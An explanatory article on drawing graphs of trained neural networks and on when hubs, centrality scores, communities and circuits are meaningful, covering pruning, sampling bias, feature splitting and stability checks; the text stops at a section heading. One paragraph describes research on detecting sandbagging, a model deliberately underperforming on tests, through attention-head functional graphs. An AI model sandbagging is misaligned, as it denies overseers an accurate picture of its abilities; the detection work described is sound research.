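# When hubs and centrality in graphs of neural networks mean something

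## What is a hub, and what graphs are drawn of a neural network?

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. An edge may have a direction, a weight and a sign. Network science studies large graphs of real things, such as web pages and their links, proteins that bind to one another, or brain regions that become active together. One of its earliest findings is that a few nodes have a large share of the connections. A hub is a node with far more connections than most, or a far higher score on some measure of how central it is.

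Researchers now apply the same tools to artificial neural networks. They treat the parts of a trained network as nodes, compute how strongly the parts relate, and report hubs, central nodes, tightly linked groups and recurring wiring patterns. What these findings mean depends heavily on what the researchers choose to count as an edge and which score they choose to measure centrality.

### The parts of a transformer

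Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small and open, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the exact sum of the token's starting vector, a vector for its position and everything the earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

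MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers and attention layers do the computing. MLP layers process information within one position in the text, while attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Each attention layer consists of several heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads across all its layers. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and the match determines how much of that earlier token's "value" the head copies over. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron measures how far the residual stream points in one direction and, depending on the result, adds some amount of another direction to the stream.

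Neurons make awkward nodes, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the usual remedy, which is to train an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity h as a much longer list z:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), followed by a reconstruction W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is often 32 or more times as long as h, and training keeps nearly all of z's entries at zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, and many features have a meaning that people can recognize, such as "ends of plural noun subjects". The auxiliary network is called a sparse autoencoder if it is trained to reconstruct its own input, and a transcoder if it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

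One more term recurs throughout. Ablation means switching off or replacing a part of the network to see what changes.

### Four graphs of the same network

A weight graph comes from the trained weights alone, without running any text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, drew one for seven models. Let W be the matrix through which one part writes to the residual stream and R the matrix through which a later part reads from it. The weight of the edge is

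C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C runs from 0 to 1, and it is large when the directions that the writer uses most are the ones to which the reader is most sensitive. For two neurons it is simply the absolute cosine of the angle between one neuron's output direction and the other's input direction. The heads of GPT-2 small offer 28,512 possible edges, because a later head can pick up an earlier head's output through its queries, its keys or its values. Nearly half of these exceed the level that random orientation would give, so Wang kept only the 1,051 that stood out among pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers.

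A weight graph shows which connections the weights allow, but not whether the network uses them. Two heads' weights can align almost perfectly even if the heads never both matter on the same sentence.

In a functional graph, an edge records that two parts are active together, an idea borrowed from brain imaging. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, fed a model text token by token, recorded each neuron's activity as a time series, and set the edge between two neurons equal to the Pearson correlation of their series. (Their "neurons" are the entries of a layer's hidden state, 768 per layer in Pythia-160M, not the MLP neurons described above.) The nodes can also be heads. Correlation has no direction, though, and two nodes can be correlated because both follow a third. The functional graph overlaps somewhat with the graph drawn from weights.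 Wang found that neuron pairs with strongly aligned weights had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, against 0.03 for random pairs, but 0.31 is far too low to show that either graph can stand in for the other.

Attribution graphs cover a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and take four kinds of node: the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the output logits, and "error nodes" that hold whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

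A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of all the direct linear paths from s to t. To make those paths linear, the method freezes the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt. The edges into a feature then add up to its input exactly, which is a tidier bookkeeping than the other graphs offer. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune. With their default settings they typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

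Because attention is frozen, these graphs don't show why the model attended to a particular word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why attention went to that word, which is the interesting part. Kamath and colleagues have since added attention to these graphs. The graphs also omit inactive features, even where their inactivity explains the answer. In the graph for one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. In a joint review on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that such graphs are "execution traces", not general algorithms, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

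Researchers draw the remaining kind of graph by intervening on the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm for this called ACDC.

1. Choose a task, a set of prompts that show it, and a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not.
2. Start from the full graph of heads and MLP layers and go backwards from the output.
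3. At each edge, replace the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the model's output distribution shifts.
4. If the shift grows by less than a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

On a task about completing year ranges with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But which edges appear in such a graph depends on the task, the threshold and the kind of replacement. On two small test models, ACDC did poorly with replacements from corrupted prompts but recovered the known circuits perfectly with zeros. Testing each edge separately is slow, so many people estimate the effects from gradients, but the estimates can be poor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by one gradient method recovered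 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

An important part can also show little effect when ablated alone, because another part makes up for its loss. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two related features together had about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the figure was 0.59. Such redundancy distorts measurements of single edges.

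### Ways of being central

The simplest score is degree, the number of edges a node has. In a directed graph, in-degree and out-degree count incoming and outgoing edges separately. Where edges have weights, researchers use strength, the sum of the weights on a node's edges, s(i) = Σ w(i,j). In a neural network the weights can be negative, so a neuron with large positive and large negative connections may have a strength near zero. Some studies therefore sum the absolute values.

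Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes:

b(v) = Σ σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t)

The sum runs over all pairs s and t other than v, σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s,t|v) is the number of those that pass through v.

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Each score x(i) is proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores, x(i) = (1/λ) Σ x(j), with λ the largest value for which this works. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is a relative of it for directed graphs. Imagine a walker who follows a random outgoing edge with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. The PageRank of a node is the share of time the walker spends there:

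p(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ p(j)/k_out(j)

Here N is the number of nodes, the sum runs over the nodes j that point to i, and k_out(j) is the out-degree of j.

These scores can disagree, even on a graph small enough to check by hand. One example has six nodes and seven edges: A→B, A→C, A→D, A→F, B→E, C→E and E→F. A can represent an early part of a network and F its output.

A has the highest degree, with four edges, but its betweenness is zero because no edges lead into it. E has the highest betweenness, 2, because it lies on the only route from B to F and the only route from C to F. It gets no points for the pair A and F, since A reaches F directly. B and C get half a point each because each lies on one of the two equally short routes from A to E.

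PageRank can be computed by giving every node a base score of 1 and having it pass 0.85 of its total score along its outgoing edges in equal parts. No edge points backwards, so each score can be calculated from earlier ones. A has 1. B, C and D have 1 + 0.85 × 1/4 = 1.2125 each. E has 1 + 0.85 × (1.2125 + 1.2125) ≈ 3.06, and F has 1 + 0.85 × (0.25 + 3.06) ≈ 3.81. Dividing each score by the total of about 11.51 gives its share. D and F have no outgoing edges, so by the usual convention the random walker jumps from them to a random node. This raises every base score equally and doesn't change the shares.

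| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.087 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 0.266 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0.331 |

A has the highest degree, E the highest betweenness and F the highest PageRank. A has the lowest PageRank, but the highest if all the arrows are reversed. In a directed graph without loops, the only solution for eigenvector centrality is zero for every node, so it gives a usable ranking only if one ignores the arrows. It then ranks A first and E second. All these rankings are correct. They differ because A sends to the most places, E relays and F collects, and each score is based on a different assumption about how signals travel.

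Other terms describe groups of nodes. A community is a group more densely linked inside than to the rest of the graph. Programs usually look for communities by maximising modularity, which is the share of edge weight that falls inside the groups minus the share one would expect from the nodes' degrees alone. The participation coefficient then measures how evenly a node's edges spread over the communities:

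P(i) = 1 − Σ (k(i,c)/k(i))²

where k(i,c) is the number of edges from node i to community c. Split the example into {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, ignoring the arrows. B has only two edges but one goes to each group, so P = 0.5. A has three edges inside its group and one outside, so P = 0.375. A motif is a small wiring pattern, usually of three or four nodes, that turns up more often than in comparable random graphs. The diamond from A through B and C to E is a candidate pattern, though a single occurrence in a toy graph makes no motif.

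No agreed cut-off separates hubs from other nodes. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sums the absolute correlations of each neuron and calls the top 1% hubs. Zheng and colleagues take the 50 neurons of highest degree. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks heads of GPT-2 small by separate inlet and outlet scores, and one head in layer 4 tops both an inlet list and an outlet list. That head is an "identity head", which attends mostly to the current token. The paper leaves open whether the head is special, but a head clearly does not need a complex function to score high.

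### Trained networks as complex networks, 2018 to 2022

The idea is older than the interest in language models. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, studied a deep belief network, an early type of layered network that learns without labels. It had about 1.6 million connections and was trained on images of handwritten digits. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the raw graph has no structure to find, a problem that remains today. They therefore deleted all weights below a threshold of 0.1, and reported that their main results held at four other thresholds.

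Node strengths followed a bell curve before training and a long-tailed distribution afterwards. The researchers also tried to link a neuron's place in the graph to its function, which was harder, and they found little. Average degree and average strength correlated positively in the first layer (0.56) and negatively in the second (−0.71), and the researchers concluded that the graph analysis hardly explained how the network works. A cluster of neurons in the last layer had unusually large negative strength, but these were "dead units" that had all learned the same thing and that the network could best do without.

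La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, trained hundreds to thousands of small image classifiers and sorted them by accuracy. The raw weights barely distinguished accurate networks from inaccurate ones. Node strength distinguished them better, as its distribution was generally wider and heavier-tailed in accurate networks. But among fully connected networks that started from larger random weights, the most accurate ones showed less variation, so the pattern depended partly on the initial weights.

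*Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same group, compared strength computed from the weights with a version that also takes real inputs into account. The two were weakly correlated or not at all. This is the same gap between weight graphs and functional graphs, here in networks far simpler than a transformer. The group also calculated what strengths to expect before training. If the weights are random with variance σ², the strength of a neuron with K connections has variance Kσ², so a neuron between two wide layers will tend to have a more extreme strength than one between narrow layers. They also summarise other work of the period, in which researchers looked for motifs in trained networks and related centrality to classification accuracy.

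None of these studies settled what a hub in a neural network is useful for. Network scientists had meanwhile been arguing about hubs in other networks. Around 2000, physicists reported that the web, the internet and the networks inside cells were scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with k edges falls off as a fixed power of k. They also said that such networks survive random failures but collapse when someone removes the hubs. Statisticians who reanalysed the data found that many of these claims failed or held only in a weaker form.

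The old claims now reappear in studies of AI systems, often without the corrections. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer in turn and drew an edge to every later feature that clearly changed. This produced 1,393,850 edges, and 72 of the ablated features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 each. Kendiukhov calls this a heavy-tailed distribution "reminiscent of scale-free network architectures" and suggests that the model may be unexpectedly fragile when these roughly 70 hubs are disturbed.

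The published counts do not support the comparison. A heavy tail usually means one that falls off more slowly than an exponential. An exponential distribution with the same mean, 343 edges, would put 5.4% of features above 1,000 edges and 23% above 500, but Kendiukhov counted 1.8% and 18.7%. The distribution is lopsided, but its tail is thinner than the exponential's at both points. The suggestion of fragility, which rests on an analogy with hub proteins, may be right, but the edge counts cannot establish it.

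### What people use a hub finding to claim

The most modest use of hubs is to describe which nodes score highest in a graph built a particular way. Zheng and colleagues found that nearly 40 of their 50 hub neurons stayed hubs on every text they tried. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* found that its hubs recurred across inputs more reliably than neurons chosen by activity, but explicitly declined to treat this as direct evidence that the hubs carry the computation.

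To show that a graph's structure differs from chance, we need a null model of what the graph would look like without that structure. Wang's null model for single edges assumes that reading and writing directions are randomly oriented. C² would then average exactly 1/768 in GPT-2 small, and it is at that level in untrained models.

Zheng and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict how well GPT-2 would do on a text. Models given the correlation graph explained 85% of the variance in performance, compared with about 40% for models given the neurons' average activity. Such predictions could be useful for monitoring even if no hub affects GPT-2's output.

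A causal claim requires an intervention. Wang's weight graph contains a community of 30 heads that includes all five known induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Ablating the community destroyed 94.7% of this copying ability, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show what the other 25 heads do.

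A claim about mechanism has to state what a part receives, what it computes and how the result changes the output. Such an account exists for induction. An earlier head marks each position with the token before it, and the induction heads match that mark through their keys and copy the token that came next. In Wang's graph, the right earlier head ranks first among the components that write into the keys of each of the five induction heads. But Elhage and colleagues had already explained induction heads in 2021, using the same weight-based score, which they applied by hand to a few heads of small models. Wang also picked out the induction heads of GPT-2 small by their behaviour. The graph therefore confirmed the wiring of a mechanism that researchers already understood.

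Safety claims need the strongest evidence. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's functional graphs when it answers honestly and when it sandbags (deliberately does worse on a test than it can). The hypothesis is that sandbagging changes the organisation of the heads in a stable way. A developer could rely on such a change as a warning sign only if it also appeared in models and on prompts that were not used to find it, and did not appear when a model did badly because it lacked the ability.

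## Would the same hubs appear if the graph were drawn differently?

Before counting edges, researchers decide what to treat as a node, which weak edges to drop, how much to prune and which prompts to run. Any of these choices can create or erase a hub. The best-studied example comes from maps of the internet.

### Maps traced from a few computers

Researchers map the internet with traceroute, a tool that lists the routers on the path from one computer to another, because they can't get a list of physical connections from the routers themselves. They run traceroute from a few computers they control to many destinations and combine the paths into a map. The reports around 2000 that the internet is scale-free, meaning that its degrees follow a power law, relied partly on such maps.

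Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002), in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, tried the procedure on a graph they had built. It had 100,000 nodes and 749,678 randomly placed edges, so the degrees clustered around an average of 15 and there were no real hubs. They picked one source and 1,000 destinations, found the shortest path to each destination, and kept only the nodes and edges on those paths. The resulting map had a long-tailed degree distribution that one could easily mistake for a power law. The long tail remained with five and ten sources.

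The cause was missing edges. The map included every edge of a few nodes but only a small fraction of the edges of most others, and that fraction fell with distance from the source. The cause was not that shortest paths favour well-connected nodes, because the nodes on the map had about the same true degrees as nodes in general.

This happens because an edge gets onto the map only if it leads to a node that the search has not reached. Near the source, almost every edge leads to a new node. Further out, the search has already reached most of a node's neighbours by other routes, so the edges to them stay off the map. In *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* (2005), Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this process produces a power-law degree distribution even when every node has the same degree. If every node has 15 edges, their formula gives a map on which about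 78% of nodes have one visible edge, 6% have two and only 0.5% have all 15.

Tracing can distort a graph only so far, because it hides edges but never adds them. *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*, by Clauset and Moore, showed that when a random graph is traced from one source, the share of nodes with k visible edges falls roughly as 1/k, but only up to about the average degree. An ordinary node can look like a hub beside nodes that have more of their edges hidden, but a node with 15 edges cannot appear to have 1,000.

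Lakhina and colleagues also traced a graph that did have a power law, and the map looked much like the original, so a heavy-tailed map can come from a network with or without one. According to *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007), later experiments persuaded some researchers that they could ignore the bias if they traced from enough sources and only wanted to tell a scale-free network from one with evenly spread connections.

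### Tracing backwards from one output

Attribution graphs also start from one end. The researcher picks an output, usually the word the model predicts, and works back towards the input. The resemblance is only partial, so the hubs in these graphs aren't necessarily artefacts of the same kind.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a tracing method that runs one backward pass through the network for each target node to get the weights of all the edges into it. The method records an edge even if it has already reached the feature by another route, so it lacks the mechanism that produced the false internet hubs. Before pruning, a target's in-degree includes every source in the graph.

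Out-degree is less trustworthy. The graph shows an edge between two features only if it includes both, and it selects features by their influence on the chosen output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the tracing to the 7,500 most influential features. Suppose one feature feeds 40 later features, of which five affect the chosen word, and another feeds ten that all affect it. The graph will show out-degrees of about five and ten, ranking the second feature above the first. The second feature is a hub for that word, but not necessarily for the network as a whole.

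The remedy, as with the internet, is to trace from more endpoints. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs traced from a concept at successive layers. From the early middle layers on, the graphs for neighbouring layers had an overlap of about 0.9 (the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either). That is reassuring, but moving the endpoint by one layer is a milder test than tracing from unrelated outputs would be.

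### Studying only part of a network

Even sampling nodes at random can change the shape of a degree distribution. Stumpf, Wiuf and May argued in 2005 that a random sample of the nodes in a scale-free network is not itself scale-free. If each node is sampled with probability p, a sampled node with k edges keeps about pk of them.

*The effects of incomplete protein interaction data on structural and evolutionary inferences* illustrates this with a network whose best-connected protein has 283 partners. In samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the nodes, its most likely number of partners falls to about 226, 170, 113 and 57, but it remains a hub. By contrast, a node with two edges loses both 64% of the time in a 20% sample, and the study leaves such isolated nodes out of the degree distribution.

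Others think this matters less in practice. *Deducing topology of protein-protein interaction networks from experimentally measured sub-networks* reports that samples of scale-free networks closely resembled the originals. It adds that a random network loses the characteristic peak in its degree distribution only if the sampled nodes average fewer than two edges, and most measured protein networks average more. *Topological and statistical analyses of gene regulatory networks* argues that sampling edges instead of nodes keeps subnetworks scale-free.

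These arguments mostly concern random samples, but researchers who study neural networks rarely sample at random. Wang kept only the head connections that stood out from comparable pairs, and attribution tools keep the features with the most influence. In both cases, a node's chance of staying in the graph or keeping its edges depends on what the researcher then wants to measure.

### Splitting and merging features

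The number of features in a graph depends partly on how many the researchers allowed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes feature splitting, a well-known problem in which training can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones when the dictionary (the full list of available features) is made larger.

A feature for capital cities might have 12 edges, three incoming and nine outgoing. If a larger dictionary replaces it with separate features for European, Asian and American capitals, which of them, if any, are hubs depends on which of the original edges each one keeps.

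| Each new feature inherits | Its degree | Neighbours' degrees | Total edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| a separate third of all the edges | 4 | unchanged | 12 |
| all incoming edges and a third of the outgoing ones | 6 | the 3 sources gain 2 each | 18 |
| all the edges | 12 | all 12 neighbours gain 2 each | 36 |

The same computation can thus have one hub, none or three, depending on how the graph is drawn. In the last two cases, some of the neighbours also rise in the ranking, although nothing about them has changed.

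If all three features are active together and share the original activity equally, an edge that weighed 0.09 becomes three edges of 0.03, and a cut-off of 0.05 deletes them all. But on a single prompt about Paris, perhaps only the European feature is active, and it may keep all 12 edges. In that case each prompt's graph still has a hub, but each feature appears only about a third as often across prompts as the original did, if the prompts cover the three regions evenly.

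Attribution graphs are usually too large to read, so researchers also merge features with similar roles into a "supernode". If three features have four separate neighbours each, merging them creates a hub with 12 edges where there was none. If the three share the same 12 neighbours, the merged node also has 12 edges, but each neighbour loses two edges. Any edges among the merged features disappear. If the researcher then merges the 12 neighbours into four groups, the hub's degree drops to four.

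Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, show how much two reasonable groupings of the same graph can differ. Their graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 features. Their program put 458 of them into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had put 21 into five. The researchers then tried to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin by amplifying the Dallas groups and suppressing the other state's. This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Dallas groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. The other states' groups were automatic in both cases. Both Dallas groupings therefore contain features that affect the answer, but the test barely distinguishes between them, and degrees in a graph of eight nodes are hardly comparable to degrees in a graph of 1,182.

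The choice of grouping algorithm also affects which hubs appear. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped the same neurons with several algorithms and measured how uneven the group sizes were, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. With 16 groups, their preferred method scored 0.34 and one standard method scored 3.81. The second score is close to the maximum for 16 groups, which means that one group contained nearly all the neurons. Such a group would be a hub in almost any graph. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand.

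Even without a change in size, a new training run can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found the dictionaries shared 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give two reasons to be less alarmed by this. The features that recur carry most of the useful signal, and many of the others describe the same few dimensions of activity, which each run divides up differently.

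Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many recurring transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. When they enlarged the dictionary for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from 32,000 features to a million, the number that recurred in another run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, so the recurring share fell from about 30% to 2%. They conclude that only the neuron-like features recur, but by their own counts these make up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary and 48% in the largest. Still, there is better reason to expect a hub to appear in another dictionary if it closely matches a neuron.

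Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces called subcomponents, instead of building a dictionary of its activity. They train the pieces so that the model still works when any combination of the ones it doesn't need on a given input is switched off. When they raised the permitted number of subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed. This removes the arbitrary choice of how many pieces to use, at least in the models they have tried.

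### Where to cut

Suppose node A has three edges of weight 0.9 and node B has ten edges of weight 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.1, B has the higher degree, ten to three. With a cut-off of 0.3, B has no edges and A still has three. Without a cut-off, A has the greater strength (the sum of its edge weights), 2.7 to 2.0.

Most attribution graphs use a relative cut-off instead. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. The number of features this keeps depends on how evenly influence is spread. An 80% rule keeps only two features if they carry 50% and 30% of the influence, but it keeps 80 if 100 features carry 1% each. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image-generating model, the same 80% rule left a median of 310 nodes when the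 target feature was in the image stream and 493 when it was in the text stream, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Comparing hub degrees between those two sets of graphs would partly measure how evenly influence is spread.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each attribution graph at nine settings. The surviving sets of edges had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. An overlap of 0.33 between two sets of equal size means that half the edges in each are also in the other. Parekh deliberately paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa, which lowers the overlap, so the settings analysts ordinarily choose may produce graphs that differ less.

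Few edges survived all nine settings, but those that did carried about 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Degree counts strong and weak edges equally, so it depends heavily on the many weak edges that appear in some settings and not others. Strength, the sum of a node's edge weights, should change less between settings. Parekh did not test this on centrality scores, but the test would be easy.

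The rule for pruning can matter even more than the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues gave their small model the prompt "The princess lost her crown" and looked for the subcomponents that predict "her". A lenient rule, which only requires the set to predict the word with everything else switched off, left six subcomponents. A stricter rule, which also requires the set to work when an adversary switches some of the others partly back on in a combination chosen to do the most damage, left 150. On the near-identical prompt about a prince who lost "his" crown, the two rules left six and 160.

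The program also applies a penalty for each subcomponent it keeps, and the researchers set its weight to 1.0 for the lenient rule but to 0.09 and 0.05 for the strict one on the two prompts. A lower penalty also leaves more subcomponents, so the stricter rule alone may not explain the whole jump from six to 150, and we can't infer anything about princes and princesses from the small difference between 150 and 160. The two large graphs shared 95 subcomponents at the same positions, an overlap of about 0.44.

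The lenient graph is still misleading. Its six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, but under adversarial switching the probability falls below 0.0005. With the 150-subcomponent graph, it is 0.443 under the same switching. The lenient graph consists of two chains, one of four subcomponents and one of two, so it cannot contain a hub. In a graph of 158 subcomponents for a prompt about closing a bracket, however, one attention subcomponent feeds many later nodes. Removing it ruins the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it mainly sets the usual size of the activity and does nothing sophisticated.

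### New data, new wording, new settings

The graph can also change with the data used to produce it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for circuits, the small subgraphs that researchers extract to explain one behaviour. They used three language models, three simple tasks and a common gradient method, and resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with fresh datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

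Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The gradient shortcut added noise, often enough for the variation to exceed the average effect.

They also changed the method's settings, and the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.071. That value comes from a task with tiny circuits, and would result if a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge. Those circuits were also poor explanations, since they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A better example is a task about predicting a later year, where two settings gave circuits of ten and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits matched the model's answer about 80% of the time, so the method had found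 two nearly separate explanations that worked about equally well.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation from resampling by scoring edges more carefully. But when they found a circuit for each prompt separately, the circuits depended on the wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

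This seems to contradict the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. The most likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over whole datasets before extracting a circuit, and averaging can hide such groups. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb task. Averaging is risky when looking for hubs because a node with six edges under one template and six different edges under another has 12 in the combined graph, though it has only six under either template.

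*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) has the widest search through settings. It ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small, with each setting taken from a published implementation. All of them used a single task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

Much of this comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had ten edges, and more than a third had at least 2,000. Almost a quarter of all pairs contain one of each, and these cannot overlap by more than 0.5% even if the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one. Mahale therefore also summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers contribute most and how many parts are involved. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Among circuits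 of equal size the figure was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. So the circuits do carry information about the model, but there is still a fair chance that one analyst will find that the early layers contribute most and another will find that the late layers do.

The choice of metric (how the output is scored) affected these statements most, and the random sample of prompts hardly affected them. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling matters a good deal, but they compared individual edges. A new sample of prompts seems to replace many edges without changing the rough description. A claim about one particular hub is more like a claim about individual edges than like the rough description.

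A method can also be designed to give stable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 1,000 random deletions to find circuits in an image classifier that provably withstand limited changes to the data. Across 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. That answers the objection about noise, but a stable method can still be wrong, just as a rule that always picked the ten largest weights in a network would have an overlap of 1 whether or not those weights mattered.

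### Checking a ranking of hubs

Psychologists who draw networks of symptoms have the same problem, because they often report the most central symptom using data from a few hundred patients. In 2018 Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried proposed a check that has become routine in that field. *A psychological network analysis of self-reported spatial cognitive strategies* describes the steps.

1. Draw the graph from all the cases and compute each node's centrality.
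2. Drop a random share of the cases, draw the graph again and recompute the scores.
3. Correlate the new scores with the original ones, and repeat this many times.
4. Drop larger and larger shares of the cases.

The correlation stability coefficient is the largest share of cases one can drop and still have, with 95% probability, a correlation of at least 0.7 between the recomputed centrality scores and the original ones. *A network analysis of anger, shame, proposed ICD-11 post-traumatic stress disorder* gives the usual cut-offs as a minimum of 0.25 and preferably 0.5. The coefficient can differ between centrality measures on the same graph. In *Network analysis of comorbid internet addiction, anxiety, and depression symptoms*, it was 0.75 for strength but 0.517 for betweenness, which depends on shortest paths that a change in one edge can reroute.

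For a language model, the cases would be prompts or texts. Each round has to repeat the whole procedure, including the pruning, because resampling a finished graph would miss most of the instability described above. Méloux and colleagues suggest a comparable standard for circuits, an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They call this standard tentative, and their own circuits fall well short of it.

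A high correlation across all nodes is also not enough to support a claim about hubs. If the top ten of 1,000 nodes change places with the next ten, the rank correlation stays above 0.9999, yet the list of ten hubs is entirely new. A better measure is how many of the top nodes remain, which Zheng and colleagues reported for their hub neurons. Graphs drawn from weights alone have no prompts to drop, but one can vary the cut-off, or retrain the network from a different seed and see whether a node with the same role is still a hub.

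## What should a hub or a community be compared with?

To check whether a hub or community would have appeared anyway, researchers compare the graph with a null model, a family of random graphs or untrained networks that resemble the real one but lack the claimed structure. Even a hub that reappears with every prompt and setting may be unremarkable, because a network that had learned nothing might have one in the same place. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head in the first layer can write to 132 later heads, while a head in the second-to-last layer can write to only 12, so the early head will probably have more outgoing edges even if connections form at random.

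The test works the same way for any null model. Researchers pick a statistic, such as the modularity or a node's betweenness, compute it for the real graph and for many random ones, and count how many random graphs score at least as high. If none of B random graphs scores that high, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random graphs are enough for a p-value below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. Many studies also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real value and the random graphs' mean.

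The hard part is choosing which properties the random graphs should share with the real one. The test cannot detect the shared properties, and a positive result could come from any of the others.

### Random graphs that keep the degrees and the order

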